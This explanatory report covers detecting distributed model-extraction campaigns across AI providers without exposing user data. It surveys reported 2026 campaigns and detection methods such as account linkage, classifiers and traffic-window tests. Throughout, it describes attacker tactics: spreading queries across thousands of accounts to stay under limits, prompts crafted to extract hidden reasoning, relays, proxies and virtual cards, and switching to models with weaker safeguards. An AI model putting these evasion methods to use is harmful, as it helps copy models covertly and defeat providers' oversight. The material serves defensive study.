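# Detecting model extraction campaigns across AI providers without exposing user data

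## What is a distributed extraction campaign, and who sees which part of it?

Model extraction is the copying of an AI model's abilities through its public interface. Someone sends the model many questions, keeps the answers, and trains a second model to answer the same way. They usually do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text, called a prompt, and get text back. An extraction campaign is an organised, unauthorised effort to do this. A distributed campaign uses many accounts, often at several providers at once. A provider is any company that offers access to a model, whether it developed the model or only hosts it. When a campaign spans several providers, none of them has the whole campaign in its records. Providers could look for such campaigns together, but they would have to compare records that mostly concern ordinary customers.

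### How copying works

Distillation is a training method in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" model's answers to a set of prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method widely used and legitimate, and says developers routinely distil their own models to sell smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission.

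The copier first picks an ability it wants, such as solving maths problems or writing code, and gathers prompts that exercise it. Public problem sets are sufficient. More careful copiers can use active learning, which *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes as a way to pick the most informative prompts, so that each paid request teaches the student more.

Next, a script sends the prompts and saves the replies. Classical distillation also used the teacher's probabilities for each possible answer, but *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that a copier working through an API mostly has to rely on the text. That makes the teacher's written reasoning valuable, and some campaigns use prompts designed to elicit it. Others have the teacher invent practice tasks or grade a student's attempts.

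Then comes the training. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, write the student's task as minimising an average over everything that $K$ accounts have collected with $T$ prompts each:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; q_i, x_i), \qquad N = K \times T$$

$N$ is the total number of prompt-answer pairs, $q_i$ is a prompt, $x_i$ is the teacher's answer, $\theta$ is the student's adjustable numbers, and $\ell$ measures how badly the student predicts that answer. The formula gives every pair the same weight, whichever account it came from. Their bound on the gap between the student's results on collected examples and on new ones shrinks like $1/\sqrt{KT}$, so it depends only on the total number of pairs, $KT$. 3,000 accounts sending 60 prompts each are therefore as useful for training the student as one account sending 180,000.

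Copying a narrow skill can take only a few thousand question-answer pairs. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports that a student model with 360 million parameters gained 10.4 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after training on 3,000 pairs. The copier ends up with a different model that behaves like the teacher on the targeted skill, without obtaining the teacher's parameters.

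Extraction differs from authorised distillation in that the provider has not permitted it. Both can use the same prompts and the same training, so they can't be distinguished from a single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as covert, industrial in scale and unauthorised, and adds that it typically depends on fraud involving fake accounts, stolen cards and stolen login credentials. The evidence of permission or fraud is in contracts and account records.

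The volume of similar prompts is better evidence of a campaign than their content, though it isn't conclusive. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and reason transparently. Such a prompt is unremarkable on its own and becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. But many honest customers also send repetitive prompts in bulk. A company may spread one queue of jobs over several of its own keys (the credentials that let software use an account), and Khilar included such a company in the timing tests because it "looks exactly like a campaign". *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) also describes a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts, and hundreds of students working on the same problems before a homework deadline.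 Khilar calls this tendency of ordinary users to behave alike "benign coordination", and it is a problem for every detection method.

### An invented campaign of 3,000 accounts

Suppose a company wants 5.4 million exchanges in thirty days, or 180,000 a day. A single account would have to send about two requests a second, day and night. The company instead buys access through 3,000 accounts from a transfer station, a grey-market proxy service that resells model access through pools of accounts. Each account sends 60 prompts a day. Alder, a developer, has 1,200 of the accounts. Birch, a cloud platform that hosts Alder's model, has 800, and Cedar, a rival developer, has 700. The remaining 300 are at a routing service, a legitimate intermediary that sends customers' requests to many providers' models. The requests from these 300 accounts go to Alder's and Cedar's models.

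A limit of 1,000 prompts per account per day would have stopped the single account within eight minutes. The 3,000 colluding accounts each send 60 prompts a day, or 6% of that limit. Alder would have to set the limit below 60 to slow the campaign, but a programmer using an AI coding tool can send more than that in an afternoon. If the limit were 30, the campaign's operators could maintain the same volume by doubling the number of accounts.

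Monitors that check one account at a time for odd behaviour fail for the same reason. Khilar gave each colluding account the volume of a typical user, and per-account monitors caught the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) finds the signal in a window of traffic taken as a whole, where many queries may each look plausible alone. For a distributed campaign, that window must include many accounts.

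Spreading the work over several companies protects the campaign even from a provider that looks at many accounts together. If Alder finds and closes all 1,200 of its colluding accounts, the software can move their load to the 1,800 accounts at other companies, which then send 100 prompts a day each instead of 60. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) reports that campaigns switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and that they spread over providers and platforms "to avoid single-point detection". The agencies say campaigns also do this because different models are good at different things.

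The parts of a campaign may also look different at each provider. Anthropic reported a campaign that took its answers from another developer's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. If Cedar's 700 accounts did only grading, their prompts would not match those at Alder, and a simple comparison would not reveal the connection. Transfer stations make campaigns even harder to detect by mixing their prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

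### Who sees what

Alder has the fullest view, but only of its direct customers. OpenAI logs API prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default to catch abuse, and treats account, billing and usage data as a separate category. A developer's servers also receive the network address behind each direct request. A provider can use records like these to attempt account linkage, which means connecting accounts that share addresses, cards, devices or request data. Anthropic traced campaigns to particular companies this way.

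Birch's 800 accounts use Alder's model, but Alder may see none of their prompts. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, AWS stores any data it retains and does not share it with the model's developer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS retains only the traffic flagged by a classifier for most OpenAI models and all traffic for Claude Fable 5, in both cases for up to 30 days. These arrangements can change quickly. In June 2026, AWS still required customers to agree to share data with the developer before they could use Fable 5. The arrangements also vary within one cloud. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, AWS keeps the records when a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, while Anthropic keeps them when the customer uses a different product, Claude Platform on AWS.

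The routing service has login and payment details for its 300 colluding accounts but may know little about what they asked. OpenRouter, one such service, does not store prompts by default, with exceptions for customers who opt in, for child-abuse screening and for some models with safety retention. It does store metadata such as the length and speed of each request. Alder and Cedar receive the prompts but not the customers' identities. Where a developer requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hashed one, a scrambled code that stands for the user without revealing the name. If a business customer supplies no identifiers for its own users, the developer sees them all as one user. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar scheme, meant to let developers act against one abusive user without cutting off everybody else. Hashing identities is a sensible privacy measure, but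 it also means that Alder cannot, on its own, link a routed account to a card or an address.

A payment processor sees no prompts, but if Alder and Cedar use the same one, it can notice a single card paying for accounts at both. A campaign can avoid this by giving every account its own virtual card. Anthropic has reported virtual cards being used together with disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes.

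| Party | Colluding accounts in view | Prompts and answers | Network addresses | Payment data | Account history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (developer) | 1,200 direct, plus routed traffic under codes | Direct and routed; none from Birch | Direct customers only | Direct customers only | Direct customers only |
| Birch (cloud platform) | 800 | Whatever the contract lets it retain | Yes | Yes | Yes, including other cloud services |
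| Cedar (rival developer) | 700 direct, plus routed traffic under codes | Direct and routed | Direct customers only | Direct customers only | Direct customers only |
| Routing service | 300 | Passes them on, seldom keeps them | Yes | Yes | Yes, including which models each customer used |
| Payment processor | Any that pay through it | None | Perhaps at checkout | Yes, across merchants | Payments only |

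Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes. Automated checks still run, but the established ones judge each interaction by itself. A provider can therefore refuse a bad prompt on Monday and be unable to tell on Friday that 400 accounts had sent versions of it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also argues that monitors can correlate activity across time and accounts only if somebody stores it for a while.

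OpenAI grants zero retention only to customers it has approved, so a new fake account is unlikely to have it. But a key stolen from an approved customer would have it, and transfer stations do use stolen keys. OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a compromise in which the content can stay in storage that the customer controls while automated systems search it for patterns. In OpenAI's version, its staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, which gives them little to compare with another provider's records. In Anthropic's version, the alert goes to the customer, which helps if a thief is using the customer's key but not if the customer is running the campaign.

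### Whom the data needs protecting from

Most of the people whose data could be exposed are not suspects. To find 3,000 colluding accounts, providers have to search through millions of others. Even the campaign's own traffic can contain outsiders' private information, because some of it comes through relays, services that forward their own users' requests to another company's model. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of end users in this kind of traffic, and thought it likely that many of them didn't know where their requests had been sent.

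"Without exposing user data" therefore needs a list of those who should not learn it:

- Rival providers. If Alder and Cedar simply swapped customer lists, each would learn who the other's clients are, and prompts can hold those clients' trade secrets.
- The coordinating body. An organisation that gathered records from all the companies would know more than any of them, and its own staff could misuse what it held.
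- Governments. The three agencies want information-sharing that includes the US government and its allies. A customer may trust a company with a prompt and not trust a state with it, and a state can demand a pool of records once one exists.
- Outsiders, meaning both hackers who break into the system and anyone who reads an indicator (a shareable piece of evidence, such as an address or a prompt template) after it has leaked or gone public.
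- A participant who probes the system. Cedar could enter the names of 500 companies it hopes to win as customers, in place of real suspects, and note which ones Alder's side recognises.

A safeguard against one of these may be useless against another. For example, encryption could keep the coordinating body from reading anything, but Cedar would still get its 500 answers.

### How to measure a detector

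The true-positive rate is the share of guilty cases that a detector flags. If Alder's detector flags 900 of its 1,200 colluding accounts, the rate is 75%.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. If Alder has a million ordinary accounts and the detector flags 500 of them, the rate is 0.05%.

The base rate is the share of accounts that are colluding. In Khilar's tests of query monitoring, it ranged from 14% to 50%, but 50 colluding accounts among 100,000 at a working service would be only 0.05%. At a base rate that low, a detector with even a small false-positive rate can flag more innocent accounts than colluding ones.

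All of these depend on whether a case is an account, a group of accounts or a stretch of time. Khilar's monitor is designed to raise false alarms in at most 1% of the weeks without a campaign, but that figure doesn't specify how many customers would be named in each false alarm.

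## What do the campaigns reported in 2026 show?

Almost everything public about real extraction campaigns comes from companies that say rivals copied their models, or from the US government. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each described campaigns in 2026, and three US agencies issued a joint advisory. None of them released the underlying logs. The companies they named are all Chinese, and China's government has rejected the accusations. The published figures are still the best available guide to how a campaign spreads its work across accounts and providers.

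### How large the campaigns were

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's model. The operators tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. Their questions covered many kinds of task, and Google inferred that the operators hoped to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened. It didn't name any company or say how many accounts sent the prompts, so the case is evidence of extraction but not of a distributed campaign.

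Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers by name. It counted over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

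In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), the letter reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report gave a figure of over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

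Growth after the letter could explain the difference. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell in May or later, the other 122 million would average 2.2 million a day over the 56 days to the end of July, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The September report describes two main pools, one of nearly 5,000 accounts and one whose size it doesn't give. When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

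### Campaigns that used real customers' requests

Anthropic's September report also accuses Moonshot of acting as a relay, giving Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using a Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In all, Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot.

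Anthropic reports that DeepSeek selected customers who used its models through certain coding tools and forwarded some of their requests to Claude. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges in this campaign in 14 days of July. Xiaomi, the phone maker, answered customers with its own MiMo models but saved the conversations and replayed them through Claude. It sent over 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days of March and April. Most arrived as a free trial of a MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to collect material.

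Relayed requests are hard to spot with a detector that looks for artificial prompts, because real people wrote them while doing real work. Their topics and wording vary as much as those of other customers' requests. Signs of a relay are more likely to appear in the accounts, the network paths or any standard text the operator adds.

Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, got some of its data by buying transcripts from vendors instead of querying Claude itself. The vendors had obtained the transcripts from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. Comparing suspicious accounts would not lead to SenseTime in such a case, because the people whose exchanges were logged were using Claude for their own purposes.

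### How little each account had to do

OpenAI described the most thinly spread campaign. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one pattern of trying to recover reasoning that OpenAI keeps hidden. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

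Dividing the reported exchanges by accounts and days gives a rough measure of how busy each campaign's accounts were. The table includes Zhipu, a developer known abroad as Z.ai. According to Anthropic, Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts over ten days to collect Claude's reasoning.

| Accused company and source | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and possibly others (OpenAI, in Johnson) | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 | 2 |
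| Moonshot, relayed requests (Anthropic) | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 | 5 or 6 |
| Xiaomi (Anthropic) | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June (Anthropic's letter) | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | 45 | About 26 |
| Zhipu (Anthropic) | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak (Anthropic) | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 | About 850 |

A limit of 200 prompts a day would have slowed Zhipu's accounts, and Alibaba's at their peak. The accounts in the other four rows averaged well under the 60 prompts a day of the invented campaign against Alder, Birch and Cedar. Two to six prompts a day is light use even for a casual chatbot user.

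The averages are crude because OpenAI counted only prompts that fitted the pattern, though the same users may have sent others, and because a pool can contain a few busy accounts and many idle ones. The counts also come without a false-positive rate. Anthropic doesn't say how many legitimate customers it banned by mistake, and OpenAI isn't sure that all the activity it saw was related.

### Traces of one provider's attackers at another

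In February Anthropic said that industry partners had corroborated some of its findings, because they had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. It didn't name the partners or say which campaigns they recognised or what they compared. Companies have evidently matched suspects across platforms at least a few times, but outsiders can't judge how well the matching worked.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest claim in their advisory of 8 September. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies reported that, besides deliberately spreading their extraction across providers as already described, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk for their developers to share and tested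 the answers they received for signs of countermeasures.

The advisory lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for both DeepSeek and Moonshot. If the lists are right, four developers each held part of the evidence against the same two companies. But some details are doubtful. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so nobody would need a fake account to copy it.

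Anthropic is more specific about Zhipu, whose campaign, mentioned earlier, used Claude mainly for grading. Zhipu's researchers wrote security puzzles based on public collections of software flaws, had another US developer's leading model solve them, and gave the solutions to Claude Opus 4.6 to grade. Anthropic presumably learned of the other model from the grading requests. If so, it had evidence of an attack on a competitor that the competitor itself may not have had.

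Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, a stronger model, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and the other developer's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. So Anthropic's safeguards helped push the campaign towards another company, which would have had no warning unless Anthropic gave it one.

Competing labs also used the same accounts. Some of the accounts that Alibaba switched to after the first ban carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too. In a separate case, Anthropic traced one account to a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for research on poxviruses. The relay's operator had logged in through proxies that a banned account farm also used. A provider that recognises a shared pool of accounts like this still has to work out whose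 requests came through it. If it shared the pool's network addresses with other providers, they might be able to block several labs at once, but they would also block any ordinary customers who bought access there.

Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax created the service to collect exchanges with the US models. If Anthropic is right, both US developers should have traffic from the service in their records.

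Techniques can also link campaigns at different providers. OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse Moonshot of recovering hidden reasoning by similar means in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI says that other companies' models had the same weakness. The first activity OpenAI noticed came more than three weeks before the surge of 24 July. Anthropic describes a comparable trial phase, in which an unnamed lab sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked. During a phase like this, a provider could warn others about the technique without sharing any customer's data.

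### A dating-app fraud split among providers

Operators can split up other kinds of misuse in the same way. Anthropic's September report describes a China-based studio, labelled GTG-15001, that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people.

The studio gave each company's model a different job. Claude played the characters and wrote about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person. A small model from another developer suggested replies for paid workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. That model also scored faces for attractiveness and screened photos and voice recordings. An image-editing model produced the profile pictures.

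Each provider therefore saw a fairly innocent-looking part of the operation. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no exchange revealed the deception or the charges. A company that receives a portrait to edit has even less evidence of them. As with Zhipu's grading requests, comparing prompts wouldn't have revealed the connection.

The studio's own infrastructure was a better lead. Anthropic published the studio's domain names, a network address and app identifiers, none of which identify the people the studio deceived. Anthropic sent further details to the other AI companies involved and says it worked with them to disrupt the operation, but it does not say what they found in their own records.

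### Who was behind the accounts?

Showing that thousands of accounts work together is easier than naming the company behind them. Anthropic has explained its reasoning in the most detail. In February it cited matching network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans. These are good kinds of evidence, but Anthropic only described them. It published a list of domains and addresses for the dating apps, but nothing comparable for the extraction campaigns.

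OpenAI has offered less support for its claim that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity. As Johnson points out, its post cited no technical evidence, and the company declined to add anything "for security reasons". The agencies' entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills that each company supposedly copied, but don't include the traffic or account records that would support the lists.

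The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as "the victim and the hero". The accusations are also not fully independent of each other. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information on distillation by early April. If companies that exchange leads name the same suspect, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had identified the suspect independently.

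The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June letter. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied in a post quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). He noted that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

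Anthropic had in fact announced Fable 5 on 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, which makes the gap 36 days. That is still a very short time to build a frontier model from scratch. It's less of an obstacle to using Fable's answers in the last stages of training, and the agencies' claims about Moonshot are mostly about those stages. However, Anthropic's own report gives little support to the claim that Moonshot used Fable 5, because its entry on Moonshot mentions only Claude's Opus models.

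China's commerce ministry said on 9 September that the US accusations had no basis in fact or law, and threatened countermeasures if the US used them to hold back Chinese companies. 冯 (2026), in *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责*, also quotes An Bo, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. An argues that the public evidence doesn't fit the claim that distillation is the core of the six companies' work, whether or not they used American models' outputs. An thinks the evidence shows that companies short of computing power found more efficient ways to build and run models.

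The Fudan commentary makes a similar case, pointing to DeepSeek's published designs, which nobody could obtain just by collecting another model's answers. It also accuses the Americans of double standards, since researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained well-known models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT models. Its other example is the American coding tool Cursor, which uses a model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This example is weaker because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly for others to use.

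Some American companies also have doubts. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive published a letter on 24 July, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improved the copier's model.

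Most of these objections concern how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, and whether it counts as theft. Few dispute that large groups of accounts were querying Claude and ChatGPT in a coordinated way. That coordination matters most for detection, and Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to know about it from their own logs. It is less certain which labs were behind the accounts, particularly where several used the same pool. A provider can close colluding accounts without knowing who is paying for them, but it needs much better evidence before telling competitors or a government that a particular company is responsible.

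A lawsuit might make some of that evidence public. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin that the US companies have so far preferred lobbying to suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

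## How much can one provider detect from its own records?

A provider can look for a campaign in its account records, in the wording of individual prompts, or in the combined traffic of many accounts. Providers have published few figures on how well these methods work, so the most careful measurements come from researchers who added simulated campaigns to public text collections. In their tests, the best detector caught simple campaigns nearly every week when colluding accounts made up a large share of all accounts. No detector worked reliably when that share was closer to what a large provider would face.

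### Linking accounts

Alder, the developer in the invented example, can link any two accounts that share something unusual. These links combine into groups, so if one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares a device with a third, all three end up in the same group.

In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing across accounts. Anthropic interpreted the synchronised traffic as load balancing, in which software spreads one queue of work over many accounts. Khilar notes that Anthropic linked the accounts in Alibaba's largest campaign because they all used the same fixed prompt.

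According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI closes entire networks of linked accounts at once, removing tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks. These totals don't show how many of the closed accounts belonged to ordinary customers. The risk to ordinary customers depends on what counts as a link. For example, thousands of students may share a university's network address, and a rule that linked accounts by address alone would group them all with any colluding account on the campus.

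Operators can also remove the links between their accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot's mix of account types and access routes made its accounts harder to recognise as one operation. A careful operator who used residential proxies and a separate virtual card for every account could leave Alder with little to compare except the prompts.

### Classifiers for extraction prompts

A classifier is a model that scores each request for signs of a particular kind of misuse, and it works best when the misuse is visible in the text. For example, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and to write that reasoning out step by step. Few ordinary customers need that, and Anthropic built classifiers to recognise such prompts.

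A request to solve a maths problem gives a classifier much less information. Khilar tested one that distinguished training-dataset prompts from those people had typed into a chatbot. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught none of the simulated campaigns, because every week the accounts with the most dataset-like prompts belonged to ordinary users.

Larger models can judge a conversation better, but they still judge one conversation at a time. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate the safety of each conversation right after it replies. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. The method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. It would probably have done little against the dating-app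 studio, because the studio's individual exchanges with Claude looked like those of an honest companion app.

### Anthropic's October defences

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's measure as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". The figure therefore describes the drop in how much of Claude's hidden reasoning distillers extracted, not the share of campaigns or colluding accounts that Anthropic found.

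*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, describes the defences in more detail. Some restrict access to the models' reasoning whether or not Anthropic suspects anyone. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the history of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, which blocks one way of getting a model to reveal its earlier reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning it produced.

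Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate it or put it inside particular tags. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that the classifier blocks. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

The bans are the clearest result of detection, but Anthropic hasn't published how much of the 90 to 99% drop came from them. Restricting access to reasoning would lower the count even if Anthropic never identified another campaign. The count also presumably covers only distillers that Anthropic has recognised. Even a ban within two hours may come too late to stop a distiller from copying a narrow skill. In that time, Alder's 1,200 colluding accounts would send 6,000 prompts, twice as many as Khilar used to teach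 a small model school maths.

Hiding the reasoning makes the stolen data less useful. In Anthropic's own tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reportedly scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 71.8% for a student trained on summaries of the reasoning. The report doesn't give the student's score before training, so it's unclear how much the summaries taught it. A campaign could still collect the summaries along with the answers.

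OpenAI's results also don't measure whether it can find the accounts behind extraction attacks. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attacks on protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra in an internal test, a large improvement in keeping the reasoning secret. O’Shei also objects that hiding the reasoning hurts paying customers, who use it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

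许 gives the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifier as below 0.1%, but doesn't say whether this is a share of requests, conversations or accounts. It is most likely a share of requests, since the classifier blocks requests and Anthropic charges for them. At 0.1%, a company that sends 50,000 harmless requests a day would have about 50 blocked each day. If the rate applied to accounts instead, Alder would wrongly flag up to 1,000 of its million ordinary customers.

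### Testing a window of traffic

If neither account records nor single prompts reveal a campaign, a provider can compare many prompts at once. Early tests did this one account at a time. PRADA (Juuti et al., 2019), for example, raised an alarm when the distribution of an account's queries differed from an ordinary user's. A campaign that spreads its queries across many accounts defeats such tests because each account sends too few to raise an alarm.

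*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, by Liu, Guo and Dong, applies the same idea to a window of 1,500 prompts, which can come from any number of accounts. Software first turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. The detector then measures how much the new prompts as a group differ from past prompts by ordinary users.

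The measure is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In words, it is the average similarity among the past prompts, plus the average similarity among the new prompts, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same kind of traffic, the result is close to zero. In symbols, the squared value is estimated as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{XX} + \bar{k}_{YY} - 2\,\bar{k}_{XY}$$

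$X$ is the set of past prompts, $Y$ is the set of new ones, and $k$ is a similarity score that is close to 1 for nearly identical prompts and falls towards 0 as their meanings diverge. $\bar{k}_{XY}$ is the average score over all pairs of a past prompt and a new one. $\bar{k}_{XX}$ and $\bar{k}_{YY}$ are the averages within each set, without comparing any prompt with itself.

Liu, Guo and Dong set the alarm threshold without using any examples of attacks. They compared pairs of ordinary batches 1,000 times and took the value that 95% of the results fell below. They then measured each new window's discrepancy from each of 20 ordinary batches and raised an alarm if the average was above the threshold. Averaging smooths out chance differences, which probably explains why only 0.3% of ordinary windows set off an alarm, rather than the roughly 5% that the threshold alone might suggest.

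The tests covered 14 combinations of attack prompts and normal prompts, including medical questions and text derived from Wikipedia. The detector caught every window in which at least a quarter of the prompts came from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of windows at an attacker share of 10%, and 59.0% at 5%. A version of PRADA adapted to the same windows caught 25.4% and 18.9%, respectively, and raised false alarms in 7.3% of ordinary windows.

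The drop between 10% and 5% follows from the mathematics. If a share $\rho$ of the traffic comes from an attacker with prompt distribution $P_a$, and the rest from ordinary users with distribution $P_b$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P_b,\ (1-\rho)P_b + \rho P_a\big) = \rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_b, P_a)$$

Halving the attacker's share therefore cuts the signal to a quarter. Suppose Alder's million ordinary accounts send ten prompts a day each. Its colluding accounts send 72,000 a day, about 0.7% of the total, so the signal is about 200 times weaker than at a 10% share. Alder could in principle make up for this with a window about 200 times larger, because random noise shrinks as the window grows. But a test that sensitive would also react to small changes in what ordinary customers ask about.

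Khilar found this problem on real chat traffic, at much smaller scale. Khilar used the eight preceding weeks to set the MMD test to raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks, but it raised one in 11.6% of weeks without a campaign. The test responds to any change in the mix of prompts, and in Khilar's data, people's interests drifted and the number of active users varied from week to week. Some later weeks also contained more extreme individual users than any calibration week. Liu, Guo and Dong took their calibration prompts and ordinary test windows from the same pool, so their ordinary traffic didn't change between the two.

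The two false-alarm rates also have different units. A provider that handled 15 million prompts a day would fill 10,000 windows of 1,500 prompts, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 false alarms a day. Each would flag a window as odd without identifying which accounts to investigate.

### Finding accounts that move together

Khilar's own detector looks for a group of accounts whose prompts shift in the same direction. Khilar built it on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The development data contained about a million user messages from 98,331 network addresses over 56 weeks. WildChat's publishers had scrambled the addresses, and Khilar treated each one as an account, though several people can share an address.

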